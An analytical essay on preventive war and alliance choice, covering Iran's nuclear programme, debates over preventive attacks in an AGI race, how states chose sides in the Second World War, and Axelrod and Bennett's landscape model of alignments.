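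The dispute over Iran's nuclear programme continued after the ceasefire. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that Iran might still have enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs after further processing. By September the war was escalating again, and Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike the Pickaxe Mountain site, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran's nuclear program* (2026) reported that in November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Iran vowed not to give up any of its enriched material, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

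The attacks have delayed an Iranian bomb without removing the means to build one. They may also have made Iran more eager to have one. The Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report from March that hardliners, strengthened by the war and the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, were increasingly calling for a bomb.

A war that only delays the rival's bomb can still be worth fighting if the delay is long enough. The model assumes that victory lasts through both periods, which makes war worth 1.7 in the top row of the table. If victory lasted through only half of the second period, war would be worth 1.25, which is still better than peace. If it lasted through only the first period, war would be worth 0.8, which is worse than peace. A government considering an attack therefore needs to know how fast its rival can rebuild, which is hard to learn once the inspectors have gone.

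### How often states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers the years 1941 to 2000 and includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Actual attacks were rare, and many came during wars that had already begun. For example, the Allies raided German heavy-water supplies in Norway, and Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear program, and India considered attacking Pakistan's, but none of them did.

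Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or to consider it, if it had fought the other country before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart. These conditions describe Israel and Iran well and, apart from the history of fighting, the United States and the Soviet Union in 1949 fairly well. The United States didn't attack, so hostility can't be the whole explanation.

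The ability to retaliate seems to explain much of why some nuclear programmes were attacked and others weren't. None of today's nine nuclear powers had its nuclear sites bombed before it built its first weapon. Attackers did hit programmes in Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of those countries has built a bomb. The attacks alone don't explain this outcome. Germany had given up on a bomb before the best-known raids, Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors, and Syria fell into civil war. The countries attacked were also the least able to defend their programmes or retaliate. Most states that feared a rival's bomb have adapted to it, usually by improving their own forces or finding an ally.

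### Whether one bomb leads to another

Governments have often predicted that one state's bomb would push its neighbours into building their own. One chain of rivals fits this prediction. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb four years after the United States, China 15 years after the Soviet Union, and India ten years after China. Pakistan tested in 1998, although it could probably have built a bomb about a decade earlier.

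Many other states did not build a bomb when a rival did. Japan has none, though its neighbours China and North Korea do. South Korea and Taiwan started programmes and stopped. Egypt never built a bomb to match Israel's. Philipp Bleek (2010), in *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?*, tested the pattern statistically and concluded that one state getting the bomb rarely leads others to get it.

Nicholas Miller (2014) argues in *Nuclear Dominoes* that the old predictions were more reasonable than this makes them look. He finds that China's 1964 test did make several of its neighbours more interested in a bomb, and that the United States responded by working much harder to stop them. On this view, the prediction failed partly because the United States acted on it. In another 2014 article, on sanctions, he argues that the threat of losing American trade and aid stopped many countries from starting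 a programme.

Bleek and Miller disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A rival's bomb seems to make a state want its own, but states that want one rarely get it, partly because of outside pressure. That pressure would be harder to apply to AI, because a country would lose far more by giving AI up. Companies also copy AI models for commercial reasons, so copying should be a much more common response to a lead in AI than it has been to the bomb.

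A state may also be less likely to attack if it can easily copy its rival's AI. A state that expects to catch up in seven months faces a brief decline, and in Fearon's model a brief or small decline isn't worth a war. This argument no longer applies if AI research speeds up so much that the followers stop catching up.

### Preventive war over AI

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four things they think a government would consider: how large a shift in power it expects, how well an attack would work, what it would lose by attacking, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the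 change to be fast and the first country to build AGI to keep its lead.

Even so, both the paper and its revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that war is unlikely. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

The simple model suggests that a country that already has AGI has more reason to attack than one that is behind. It may have better weapons and defences than its rival, which would raise its chance of success and reduce its losses. A country that is behind has to attack while its rival can still retaliate at full strength. The historical evidence is mixed. The United States did not use force to keep its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. But by nearly all accounts Israel had the only nuclear weapons in the Middle East when it attacked Iraq in 1981, Syria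 in 2007 and Iran in 2025. The main difference is probably that the Soviet Union could have done terrible damage in return.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall and colleagues) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that looks harmless.

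The nuclear point is the strongest of these. At a cost of 0.5 in the model, an attack needs a more than 75 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, and at a cost of 1 even a certain victory is no better than peace. The argument from disbelief is weaker and may not hold for long, since Trump already says that whoever wins AI wins. Rendall and colleagues themselves think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

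Katzke and Futerman are more worried about an attack, because a rival might judge that it could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. They think a country can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can still win. If they are right, a comfortable lead is more likely to provoke an attack than a narrow one. That would be a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a two-year lead so that it has time to slow down for safety.

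An AI race could lead to a war over Taiwan even if no government decides to attack a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to raise the chance that a crisis there turns into a war. A Chinese government that feared falling behind would have another reason to act against Taiwan, and the American government would be more motivated to resist.

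Burdette and Demelash recommend that governments spread AI development over many well-protected sites, which would make an attack less attractive by lowering its chance of success. Proponents of MAIM want the opposite. Clark raises a harder problem. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but the leaders who are most convinced are also the most likely to attack. Keeping leaders ignorant would not solve this because, as Rendall and colleagues note, those who dismiss superintelligence will also underestimate the danger of losing control of it.

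### What would settle it

The most useful number is how long an attack would delay a large AI project. Osirak and Iran are poor guides because a uranium plant takes years to rebuild, whereas a company can keep copies of a model in several places. A government could find out more by having its own companies practise recovering from the sudden loss of their largest data centre. If they recovered within weeks, sabotage would achieve very little, and a rival that knew this would have less reason to try it. The danger of an attack would be much greater if recovery took two years.

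The pressure to attack depends on what Chinese and American leaders believe about superintelligence, not on what AI researchers believe. Government spending gives some evidence of those beliefs. A government that feared permanent defeat would probably put its spies and military planners to work on the other side's data centres, while one that expected to catch up would spend the money on chips and engineers. The real test would come if one country saw the other's lead start to grow quickly. If it then kept buying chips and copying models, as China does now, the fear of preventive war over AI would look exaggerated.

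## How states decided whether to enter the Second World War

Most governments in 1939 were not trying to dominate other countries and could not have stopped Germany alone. As Germany became more powerful than its neighbours, each of these governments could join forces against it, side with it, or stay out and wait. Political scientists disagree about which option states usually choose.

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states usually side with the weaker camp, because the stronger one threatens them. He called this balancing, and siding with the stronger camp bandwagoning. Stephen Walt amended the argument in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), saying that states balance against threats, and that how threatening a state is depends on its strength, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. Walt defined bandwagoning as siding with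 the source of danger and found it rare. He expected it mainly from weak states and states with no available ally, and near the end of a war.

By 1942 the Allies had far more people, factories and oil than the Axis, so a government that simply preferred the weaker camp should have joined Germany and Japan. Walt's amendment can explain why many more states joined the Allies, since the Axis countries had attacked so many others. But neither writer's argument fits the late 1930s well, when Germany would have been easiest to stop and hardly any governments tried.

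### Leaving the fighting to others

In September 1938 Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, a French ally with 34 good divisions and strong frontier defences. Christensen and Snyder point out in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that he would have needed most of his army to defeat the Czechs, leaving France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west. Instead of fighting, France joined Britain in signing the Munich Agreement, which gave Germany the Czech borderlands. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands six months later.

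France declared war a year after Munich, when Germany attacked Poland. By then France was in a much worse position. The German defences facing it had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283, and the German force there from eight divisions to 35.

Christensen and Snyder explain this as buck-passing, or leaving other states to stop a threat. European leaders remembered the trenches of the First World War and believed that a defending army could hold out for years, so they thought they risked little by letting an ally do most of the early fighting. Before 1914, governments had expected attackers to win quickly, so they rushed to support their allies for fear of losing them.

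Britain and France each tried to make the other do more of the defending. French leaders chose not to extend the Maginot Line, their chain of frontier forts, along the Belgian border to the sea, partly because a gap there would oblige Britain to send troops. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war secretary, suggested announcing that no British army would come, so that France would have to finish the line at its own expense. Britain eventually sent an army, but it had only about ten fighting divisions in France when Germany attacked in May 1940.

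The evidence that leaders really believed defence had the advantage is mixed. During the Munich crisis General Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that attacking the German line would be "a modernized Somme", a reference to the bloodiest British battle of 1916. But he told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that a joint attack would surely succeed. He seems to have picked whichever forecast suited his audience. Christensen and Snyder accept that the French exaggerated German defences to excuse inaction, but they think the French also really believed that France and Britain together could hold Germany as they had in 1914.

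Buck-passing also doesn't fully explain why Britain and France promised in the spring of 1939 to defend Poland. They knew they couldn't save it, and a France that cared only about avoiding casualties might have encouraged Hitler to go east. Christensen and Snyder argue that the promise secured British help for France and bought time while Germany was busy in Poland. Walt argues more simply that Hitler's intentions were unclear until he seized the Czech lands in March 1939, and that the democracies balanced against Germany once his intentions became clear. The timing supports Walt. But after declaring war the two countries did very little for eight months, which looks much more like buck-passing.

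In August 1939 the Soviet Union could ally with Britain and France or accept a better offer from Hitler of peace and land. British and French officers were in Moscow to discuss an alliance, but Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory to fight Germany. On 23 August Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that gave the Soviet Union eastern Poland and a free hand in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and part of Romania.

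Stalin expected a long war in the west. He had said in March 1939 that the democracies were unquestionably stronger than Germany, and in 1925 that the Soviet Union should be the last to enter any war, when it could tip the scales. In September 1939 he told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that he didn't mind the capitalist countries having a hard fight and weakening each other. But in 1940 France collapsed in six weeks. According to his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" When Germany attacked the Soviet Union a year later, it no longer had a French army to fight in the west, and conquered and annexed lands supplied about 40 percent of its steel.

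Those two assumptions, that the western defence was strong and that Germany would fight there first, make the pact a good example of buck-passing. The pact also brought Stalin a great deal of territory. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, notes that when a state sides with an aggressor to direct its attacks elsewhere, bandwagoning and buck-passing are almost impossible to tell apart. He also quotes Stalin's reply in 1940 to a British ambassador who wanted to restore the European balance of power. Stalin said that the old balance had oppressed the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and that he would work to prevent its return. This suggests he wanted more than safety, although the Soviet government passed a record of the conversation to Berlin, so he may have been speaking partly for Hitler's benefit.

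### Joining for a share

Schweller thinks Walt found little bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side, because Walt looked only at states under threat. A state that isn't afraid may also bandwagon because it wants something, and a promise of land will attract such a state better than a threat.

Schweller sorts states by how much more they would sacrifice to expand than to keep what they have. "Lions", at one end, are satisfied great powers that will fight hard to keep what they have. "Wolves", at the other end, are states such as Hitler's Germany that will risk everything to expand. "Jackals" want more but prefer a stronger state to do the fighting, and "lambs" are weak states that will sacrifice little either to expand or to defend themselves.

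Italy is his clearest example of a jackal, a state that joins the likely winner for a share of the spoils. Benito Mussolini signed an alliance with Germany in May 1939 but stayed out of the war that September, after asking Germany for more raw materials than it could deliver. By June 1940 the British army had escaped from Dunkirk without its equipment and the Germans were approaching Paris. According to Marshal Pietro Badoglio, the head of the armed forces, Mussolini said he needed a few thousand dead so that he could sit at the peace conference. He declared war on 10 June, hoping to gain Nice, Corsica, Tunisia and control of the Mediterranean.

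Waltz argued that states are safer and more appreciated on the weaker side. Mussolini had some reason to think the opposite, because Hitler supported his Mediterranean ambitions while Britain and France opposed them. He joined Germany, but gained only a strip of land in the Alps. Britain fought on, Italy lost its African colonies, and the king dismissed Mussolini in July 1943. Schweller argues that Italy's defeat doesn't support Waltz's claim, because Italy was on the weaker side once the United States was fighting.

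The German victories of 1940 attracted Japan too. They left the French and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia almost undefended, and "Don't miss the bus" became a popular slogan in Tokyo. In September Japan signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, in which each promised to help if a country not yet in the war attacked one of them. Three governments in south-eastern Europe joined the pact over the following months:

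| | Joined | What it wanted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 20 November 1940 | Land it had lost after the First World War | Germany occupied it in March 1944 to stop it leaving |
| Romania | 23 November 1940 | Protection, and land the Soviet Union had just taken | Changed sides in August 1944 |
| Bulgaria | 1 March 1941 | Land held by Romania, Greece and Yugoslavia | Changed sides in September 1944 |

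Hungary and Bulgaria fit Schweller's account well. Germany and Italy gave Hungary parts of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and Hitler let it take more in 1939. In 1940, Hungary and Bulgaria both gained Romanian land with German backing. By the time they signed the Tripartite Pact, they had received part of their reward and could expect more.

Romania's decision is hard to classify. In the summer of 1940 it lost about a third of its territory to the Soviet Union, Hungary and Bulgaria, and France, its old protector, had fallen. Romania then joined the Axis, even though Germany and Italy had just dictated the transfer of land to Hungary. Walt could say that Romania was a weak state with no other ally and gave in to a threat. One could also call the decision balancing against the Soviet Union with German help or, once Romanian troops invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, bandwagoning for profit. The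 Romanian government had all three motives, and the choice of label depends on which neighbour it feared most.

Schweller writes that bandwagoning rarely involves costs. That may describe what these governments expected, but Germany soon wanted them to send armies. Romania lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers on the Soviet front, and in early 1943 the Red Army destroyed a Hungarian army on the river Don. Only Bulgaria kept its troops out of the Soviet Union. Joining the stronger side can lead to ruinous losses unless the war is nearly over.

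His classification of states has another weakness. He lists France among the lambs that bandwagoned with Hitler in the 1930s, although France declared war on Germany in 1939. A label inferred from a state's behaviour can't explain that behaviour. This is less of a problem for Italy, because Mussolini had talked about dominating the Mediterranean for years before he had the chance.

### Staying out

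Spain shows that a state could want a share of the gains and still stay out of the war. General Francisco Franco had won the Spanish Civil War in 1939 with German and Italian help, and in June 1940 he offered to enter the war. In return he wanted Gibraltar, French Morocco and part of Algeria, along with food, fuel and weapons. Hitler met him at Hendaye, on the French border, on 23 October, but would not promise him the French colonies. French troops were defending those colonies against Britain, and Hitler was afraid they would change sides if he gave the colonies to Spain.

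Franco signed a secret agreement to enter the war at a date to be settled later, but no date was ever set. In December he refused to let German troops cross Spain to attack Gibraltar. By then Britain had survived the German air attacks, so Spain was likely to gain less from entering the war and to suffer more for it, since the British navy could cut off the imported grain and oil that Spain needed after three years of civil war.

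Sweden wanted only to avoid invasion, and it made concessions to Germany to do so. It sold Germany eight to ten million tonnes of iron ore in a typical year, let German soldiers on leave cross its territory to and from Norway, and in 1941 let a whole division pass through to Finland. When Germany began to lose, Sweden ended the transit of soldiers on leave in August 1943 and cut its exports to Germany sharply in 1944. Sweden was neutral throughout, but how much it helped Germany depended on how the war was going, so "staying out" covers a wide range of behaviour.

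Trade may influence whether a state enters a war. Aydin's *Choosing Sides*, a study of military disputes between 1870 and 2001, found that outside states tend to help their trading partners and to stay out when they trade heavily with both sides. Sweden traded with both Britain and Germany until April 1940, when the German occupation of Norway and Denmark largely cut it off from the west. Sweden then depended on German coal but still didn't join Germany. A single case can't refute a tendency across many disputes, but Sweden's wish to avoid fighting outweighed its trade ties.

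In October 1939 Turkey signed a treaty with Britain and France, promising help if the war spread to the Mediterranean. Italy's entry met that condition, but France was collapsing, and Turkey stayed out, using a clause that excused it from any action likely to cause war with the Soviet Union. In 1941 it signed a friendship treaty with Germany, and it sold both sides chrome, which is used to make hard steel. It declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February 1945, though its troops never fought. Turkey entered the war because the Allies had decided that only countries at war with the Axis by 1 March could attend the conference to found the United Nations.

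Schweller calls this "piling on", meaning joining a winner once the result is no longer in doubt. He also puts the Soviet attack on Japan in August 1945 in this group, but Turkey wanted to avoid a penalty, while Stalin wanted territory that the United States and Britain had promised him that February in return for entering the war. His army did a great deal of fighting to take it.

Many states that hoped to stay out of the war had no choice, because other states invaded them. Germany invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940, and the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg on 10 May. It wanted Norway's harbours and the winter shipping route for Swedish iron ore, and it wanted a way through the Low Countries into France. The Allies also invaded neutral states, on a smaller scale. Britain occupied Iceland in May 1940, and Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941.

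Belgium gave up its alliance with France in 1936, hoping that neutrality would keep it out of the next war. This made it much harder for the Belgian and French armies to plan together, and it didn't affect Hitler's plans. Churchill compared the neutrals to people feeding a crocodile, each hoping it would eat him last. Schweller calls Belgium's behaviour distancing, in which small states keep away from others in danger, hoping that the aggressor will tire, fall out with its partners or provoke a larger power before it attacks them.

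Of the larger European states, only Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the war throughout. Norway and Belgium had also declared neutrality, but Germany invaded both in 1940. The five avoided invasion mainly because neither side needed their territory enough to accept the losses of taking it.

### The United States

The United States had the most choice of any large country, since it had an ocean on either side and nobody could invade it soon. In the 1930s Congress passed laws to keep it out of another European war by banning loans and arms sales to countries at war. In November 1939 Congress allowed arms sales again, but buyers had to pay cash and carry the goods in their own ships. In practice this favoured Britain and France, which controlled the Atlantic.

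The fall of France made Britain's survival matter more to the United States, because a German victory over Britain might put the British fleet in Hitler's hands. Churchill had asked for forty or fifty old American destroyers on 15 May 1940. President Franklin Roosevelt hesitated for months, partly because Congress might object and partly because Germany would capture the ships if Britain fell. On 2 September he agreed to hand over fifty. In return, the United States received 99-year rights to bases in British territories from Newfoundland to the Caribbean, and Britain assured it that the fleet would not be surrendered. Two weeks later Congress introduced the country's first peacetime draft.

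The exchange of destroyers for bases helped Britain, but it also protected the United States in case Britain lost, because the bases guarded the approaches to the American coast. A government unsure who will win has good reason to look for arrangements that benefit it whichever side wins.

By the end of 1940 Britain was running out of money to buy weapons. Roosevelt proposed lending it weapons instead, and compared this to lending a garden hose to a neighbour whose house is on fire. The Lend-Lease Act became law on 11 March 1941 and allowed him to supply any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. Congress first appropriated 7 billion dollars, and the total reached about 50 billion by the end of the war. Most of it went to Britain and its empire, and about a fifth went to the Soviet Union, which started receiving aid in late 1941.

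American warships moved closer to the fighting that year. In July American troops began to take over the defence of Iceland. In September the navy started escorting convoys across part of the Atlantic, with orders to shoot at German submarines on sight. On 31 October a submarine sank the destroyer *Reuben James*, killing about 100 sailors. Polls still showed that most Americans would risk war to help Britain but did not want to declare it. In August the House of Representatives had voted by a single vote to keep drafted soldiers in the army.

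In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into the south of French Indochina, from which they could threaten the British and Dutch colonies. The United States froze Japanese assets and in effect stopped selling Japan oil. About four-fifths of Japan's oil had come from America, and its navy had enough for perhaps two years. The Japanese government could give up its conquests in China, or seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies before its fleet ran out of fuel. It was in the position of Fearon's declining state, which prefers war now to the peace it could get later. On 7 December Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, killing about 2,400 people and bringing the United States into the war.

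Congress declared war on Japan the next day. Roosevelt did not ask it to declare war on Germany, and the Tripartite Pact did not oblige Germany to help Japan, which had attacked first. Hitler still declared war on the United States on 11 December. He thought the two countries were already practically at war in the Atlantic, and he wanted his submarines to be free to sink American ships. He also expected Japan to keep the Americans busy for a long time, and he wanted to be sure that Japan would not make a separate peace.

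Schweller quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's remark that Hitler attacked two world powers "who asked only to be left alone." That is a fair description of the Soviet Union in 1941, but the United States was arming Hitler's enemies and hunting his submarines. Hitler still gave up something valuable by declaring war on the United States, because Roosevelt would otherwise have had to persuade a country that Japan had just attacked to fight Germany as well, and nobody knows how long that would have taken.

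Among the large powers, the United States provides the best evidence for Walt's theory. It did more as the danger increased, helped the weaker side in Europe, and wanted little territory for itself. But for over a year it supplied weapons while other countries fought, as a buck-passing state also would. Balancing is much harder to distinguish from buck-passing when a state sends aid but no army than when it does nothing to help, like the Soviet Union when Germany attacked France in 1940.

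### Weighing the odds

None of these writers gives a rule for when the same government will resist, join or wait. Italy, for example, stayed out in 1939 and joined in 1940 under the same leader and with the same ambitions. *National Decisions to Enter War* (Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita 1981), a teaching text, treats the decision as a choice under risk between joining the stronger side, joining the weaker side and staying neutral. The government estimates how likely each outcome of the war is and how much it would like or dislike each one, then picks the option with the best average result, weighted by likelihood.

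Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government rates the results as follows. If the strong side wins, having joined it is worth 3, having stayed out −2 and having opposed it −8. If the strong side loses, having joined it is worth −6, having stayed out 0 and having opposed it 3. At a 90 percent chance that the strong side wins, joining it is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 6, or 2.1. The other averages come from the same method:

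| Chance that the strong side wins | Join it | Stay out | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | -1.8 | -6.9 |
| 50% | -1.5 | -1.0 | -2.5 |
| 10% | -5.1 | -0.2 | 1.9 |

The government does best to join the strong side (bandwagon) if that side's chance of winning is above about 55 percent, to oppose it (balance) if the chance is below about 33 percent, and to stay out in between. As that chance shifts during a war, a state can therefore do all three without changing its aims.

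Mussolini's behaviour fits this quite well. He waited in September 1939, when the result was uncertain, and entered the war in June 1940, when he thought it was settled. But he overestimated Germany's chances. If its real chance of winning the whole war was nearer 50 percent, joining was worth −1.5 to him and staying out −1.0.

Turkey fits the table less well. It opposed Germany in February 1945, when Germany had almost no chance of winning, as the table suggests. But Germany's chance had probably fallen below a third by the end of 1943, when Churchill and Roosevelt were pressing Turkey to join them, and Turkey still waited for more than a year. German forces in Greece and Bulgaria were close enough to bomb Istanbul. A country can be sure that its enemy will eventually lose and still fear being attacked before then, which a table with one number for each result can't show.

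The table also assumes that a state's choice doesn't affect who wins, which is nearly true of Luxembourg but not of the United States. Suppose the strong side has a 50 percent chance of winning, but a large country could cut that to 20 percent by fighting against it. Opposing the strong side is then worth 0.8 to that country instead of −2.5, making it the best choice. Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita include a state's power in their model for this reason. They also distinguish between what a state gains if a particular side wins and what it gains from its own choice.

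In its simplest form, a state's net gain from entering the war can be written as dV + S, where d is how much its entry raises its side's chance of winning, V is how much better that side's victory would be for it than the other side's, and S is what it gains or loses by taking part. For a small state, d is close to zero, so the decision depends almost entirely on S. This is probably why Bulgaria thought mainly about the land it would get and the German troops on its border, while Roosevelt thought mainly about whether Britain would survive. *Taking Sides in Wars of Attrition* (Powell 2017) similarly models a third party with separate interests in who wins and, if it has picked a side, in being on the winning one.

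A country may also stay out of a war because others might fight instead. Suppose two bystanders would each lose 2 if the strong side won. Either could cut the strong side's chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent by fighting, but would lose 0.8 by doing so. If one fights, the expected loss of each falls by 0.6. Their combined gain of 1.2 is more than the 0.8 lost by fighting, but the country that fights gains only 0.6 of it. Each therefore waits for the other, much as Britain and France did over who should defend Belgium.

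Kim's *Third-Party Participation in Wars* (1991) discusses two findings that seem contradictory. Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita found that a state is less likely to join a war if it expects others to join, while two other researchers argued that one major power's entry makes others more likely to follow. Kim argues that the findings are compatible. One possible reason is that a state can rely on others only until it sees the war going badly without it. Another is that a new entrant can change the odds enough to attract followers, as Germany's success did in 1940.

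Ideology changes how leaders value the possible outcomes. In late May 1940, when Britain's chances looked poor, the British war cabinet discussed whether to approach Mussolini about peace terms. Churchill persuaded his colleagues to fight on, mainly because he did not believe Hitler would leave Britain independent. For him, a negotiated peace was much worse than the −2 in the example. Franco's hatred of communism didn't bring Spain into the war, but it led him to send a division of volunteers to fight the Soviet Union in 1941.

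Finally, staying out may not be possible. In the example, it is the best choice at even odds, but only by half a point. If staying out carried an 8 percent chance of invasion, and invasion was worth −8, its average would fall to about −1.56, slightly worse than joining the strong side. This assumes that joining prevents an attack. It did for Hungary for more than three years, but Germany invaded the Soviet Union despite their pact, while the Soviets were still sending it grain and oil.

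### What happens across many wars

Almost any decision can look like the best available choice in hindsight, so Altfeld and Bueno de Mesquita tested their approach on many wars. *Choosing Sides in Wars* (1979) covers wars from 1816 to 1965 and counts only states that joined in the first two months. That limit excludes Italy, the Soviet Union and the United States, which all entered the Second World War much later. States took 44 of the 2,167 opportunities to join, or about 2 percent.

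The model did best on 144 cases after 1945 in which the outside state already had an alliance with one of the countries at war, getting only 14 wrong. That figure means little without knowing how many of the 144 a forecaster would get wrong by always guessing "stays out", a guess that would have been right 98 percent of the time in the full set. The result is also weak evidence about the choices of 1940, because it comes from a period when two superpowers led most alliances.

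Recording which side a state joins is as important as recording whether it joins. Joyce, Ghosn and Bayer (2013) studied disputes from 1816 to 2001 in *When and Whom to Join* and warned that tests can mislead if they ignore which side a state joins. Suppose a shared border makes a state twice as likely to join the attacker and half as likely to join the victim. A test that counts only whether states join could show a small effect or none, even though the border mattered a great deal.

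Ruggiero (2023), in *What Makes a World War?*, used 2,436 disputes between 1816 and 2014 to compare balancing with bandwagoning. He estimated how each country weighs its own gains, its trading partners' interests and what it expects others to do. He found that wars tend to be larger when power is more unequal, because countries on the stronger side become more willing to fight. This finding supports Schweller's view more than Waltz's.

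Ruggiero had to decide which side each country that stayed out would have joined. He put it with the attacker if it was the attacker's ally or the target's rival, and with the target otherwise. His result is therefore mostly about whether countries that already lean towards a strong side will fight for it. Franco, weighing an offer from Hitler, and Turkey, which held treaties with both camps, faced a different problem because they had not yet settled which side they were on.

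Ruggiero adds that his finding doesn't mean states never balance. A government that expects its neighbours to unite against it usually won't attack, so the cases where balancing would have worked best never become wars. Balancing therefore looks rarer in the record of wars than it is. In August 1939 Hitler hoped that his pact with Stalin would frighten Britain and France into abandoning Poland. If he had been certain that they and the Soviet Union would all fight, he might have waited, and the successful threat would not appear in data on wars.

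## Whether the war's alliances could have been predicted

Studies of many wars estimate what makes states in general more likely to join one. In *A Landscape Theory of Aggregation* (1993), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett instead tried to work out the two sides of the Second World War in Europe from facts about each country in 1936. If governments choose sides because of a few facts that anyone can look up, the same method might forecast the sides in a later contest before it starts.

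### How the theory works

Axelrod and Bennett give each pair of states a propensity, a number that is positive if the two tend to get along and negative if they tend to quarrel. They multiply it by the sizes of both states, because a quarrel between Germany and the Soviet Union affects everybody more than one between Hungary and Yugoslavia. They then look for the division into two camps with the least total friction, which they call energy, a term borrowed from physics:

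E(X) = Σ sᵢ sⱼ pᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ(X)

X is one way of dividing the states into camps, sᵢ and sⱼ are the sizes of states i and j, and pᵢⱼ is the propensity between them. Σ adds the results for all pairs, counting each pair once. The distance dᵢⱼ(X) is 0 if the two states are in the same camp and 1 otherwise, so only pairs in different camps affect the total. Separating two friends raises the energy, and separating two enemies lowers it.

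Three invented states, A, B and C, have sizes 4, 3 and 1. A and B have a propensity of −2, and C has a propensity of −1 with each of them. Multiplying each propensity by the sizes of the two states gives −24 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and −3 for B and C.

| Division | Pairs in different camps | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| All together | None | 0 |
| C against A and B | A–C, B–C | −7 |
| B against A and C | A–B, B–C | −27 |
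| A against B and C | A–B, A–C | −28 |
| All three separate | All | −31 |

With at most two camps, the best division is A against B and C. It is stable because no state can lower the energy by switching sides on its own. B against A and C is not stable, because C could lower the energy from −27 to −28 by changing camps. A switch that reduces a state's own friction also lowers the energy, so the states can reach a stable division without anybody planning it. But they may get stuck in one that isn't the best, like a ball resting in a valley above the lowest one. Axelrod and Bennett call it a landscape theory because of this image of hills and valleys.

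C dislikes both of its neighbours equally and sides with the smaller one, as Waltz would expect. But if C liked both equally, with propensities of +1, the best division would be B against A and C, so C would side with the larger state. In this theory, states can balance or bandwagon, depending on whether they dislike or like their neighbours.

### The test on Europe in 1936

Axelrod and Bennett included 17 European states: the five major powers, and 12 others that had a formal defence or neutrality pact with one of them. They measured size with an index that combines population, industry and military strength. Bennett (1991), in *Full_Propensity_Maker*, sets out how they scored each pair on five factors with equal weight:

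| Factor | Score |
|---|---|
| Ethnic conflict | −1 if there was one |
| Border dispute | −1 if there was one |
| Recent war against each other | −1 if there was one |
| Religion | From −1 to +1, depending on how many people shared one |
| Type of government | +1 if the same, −1 if different, among democratic, fascist and communist states; 0 if either was another kind of dictatorship |

France and Italy, for example, had no disputes on the list. They scored −1 because one was democratic and the other fascist, and +0.975 because nearly everyone in both countries was Catholic. In the theory, they are therefore almost indifferent to each other.

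Seventeen states can form 65,536 different pairs of camps, and only two of these divisions were stable:

| Energy | One camp | The other camp |
|---|---|---|
| −94.23 | Britain, France, Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Greece, Denmark | Germany, Italy, Poland, Romania, Hungary, Portugal, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Estonia |
| −91.06 | Soviet Union, Yugoslavia, Greece | The other 14 |

The method uses few inputs, yet its better division matches the wartime alignment of 15 of the 17 states. Only 154 of the 65,536 possible divisions get at least that many right, so assigning the states by coin toss would do as well about once in 430 tries.

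The method misplaced two states, Poland and Portugal. It put Poland in the German camp, an understandable error because Poland had quarrels with both Germany and the Soviet Union, and both invaded it in September 1939. Hatamian's *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players* reports that the method moves Poland to the British side when it uses data for 1939. Portugal was neutral, which the method did not allow. Portugal had no disputes on the list and its government was classed as "other", so religion alone decided its place. Moving it to the British camp would have raised the energy only from −94.23 to −94.11.

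Axelrod and Bennett determined each state's actual side by who invaded it or was at war with it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania count as correct predictions because the Soviet Union invaded them, not because they chose Germany. At least nine of the 17 states, from Denmark to Greece, entered the war or lost their independence because a neighbour attacked or occupied them. The test therefore partly measures which states the great powers would attack, not only which side a free government would join.

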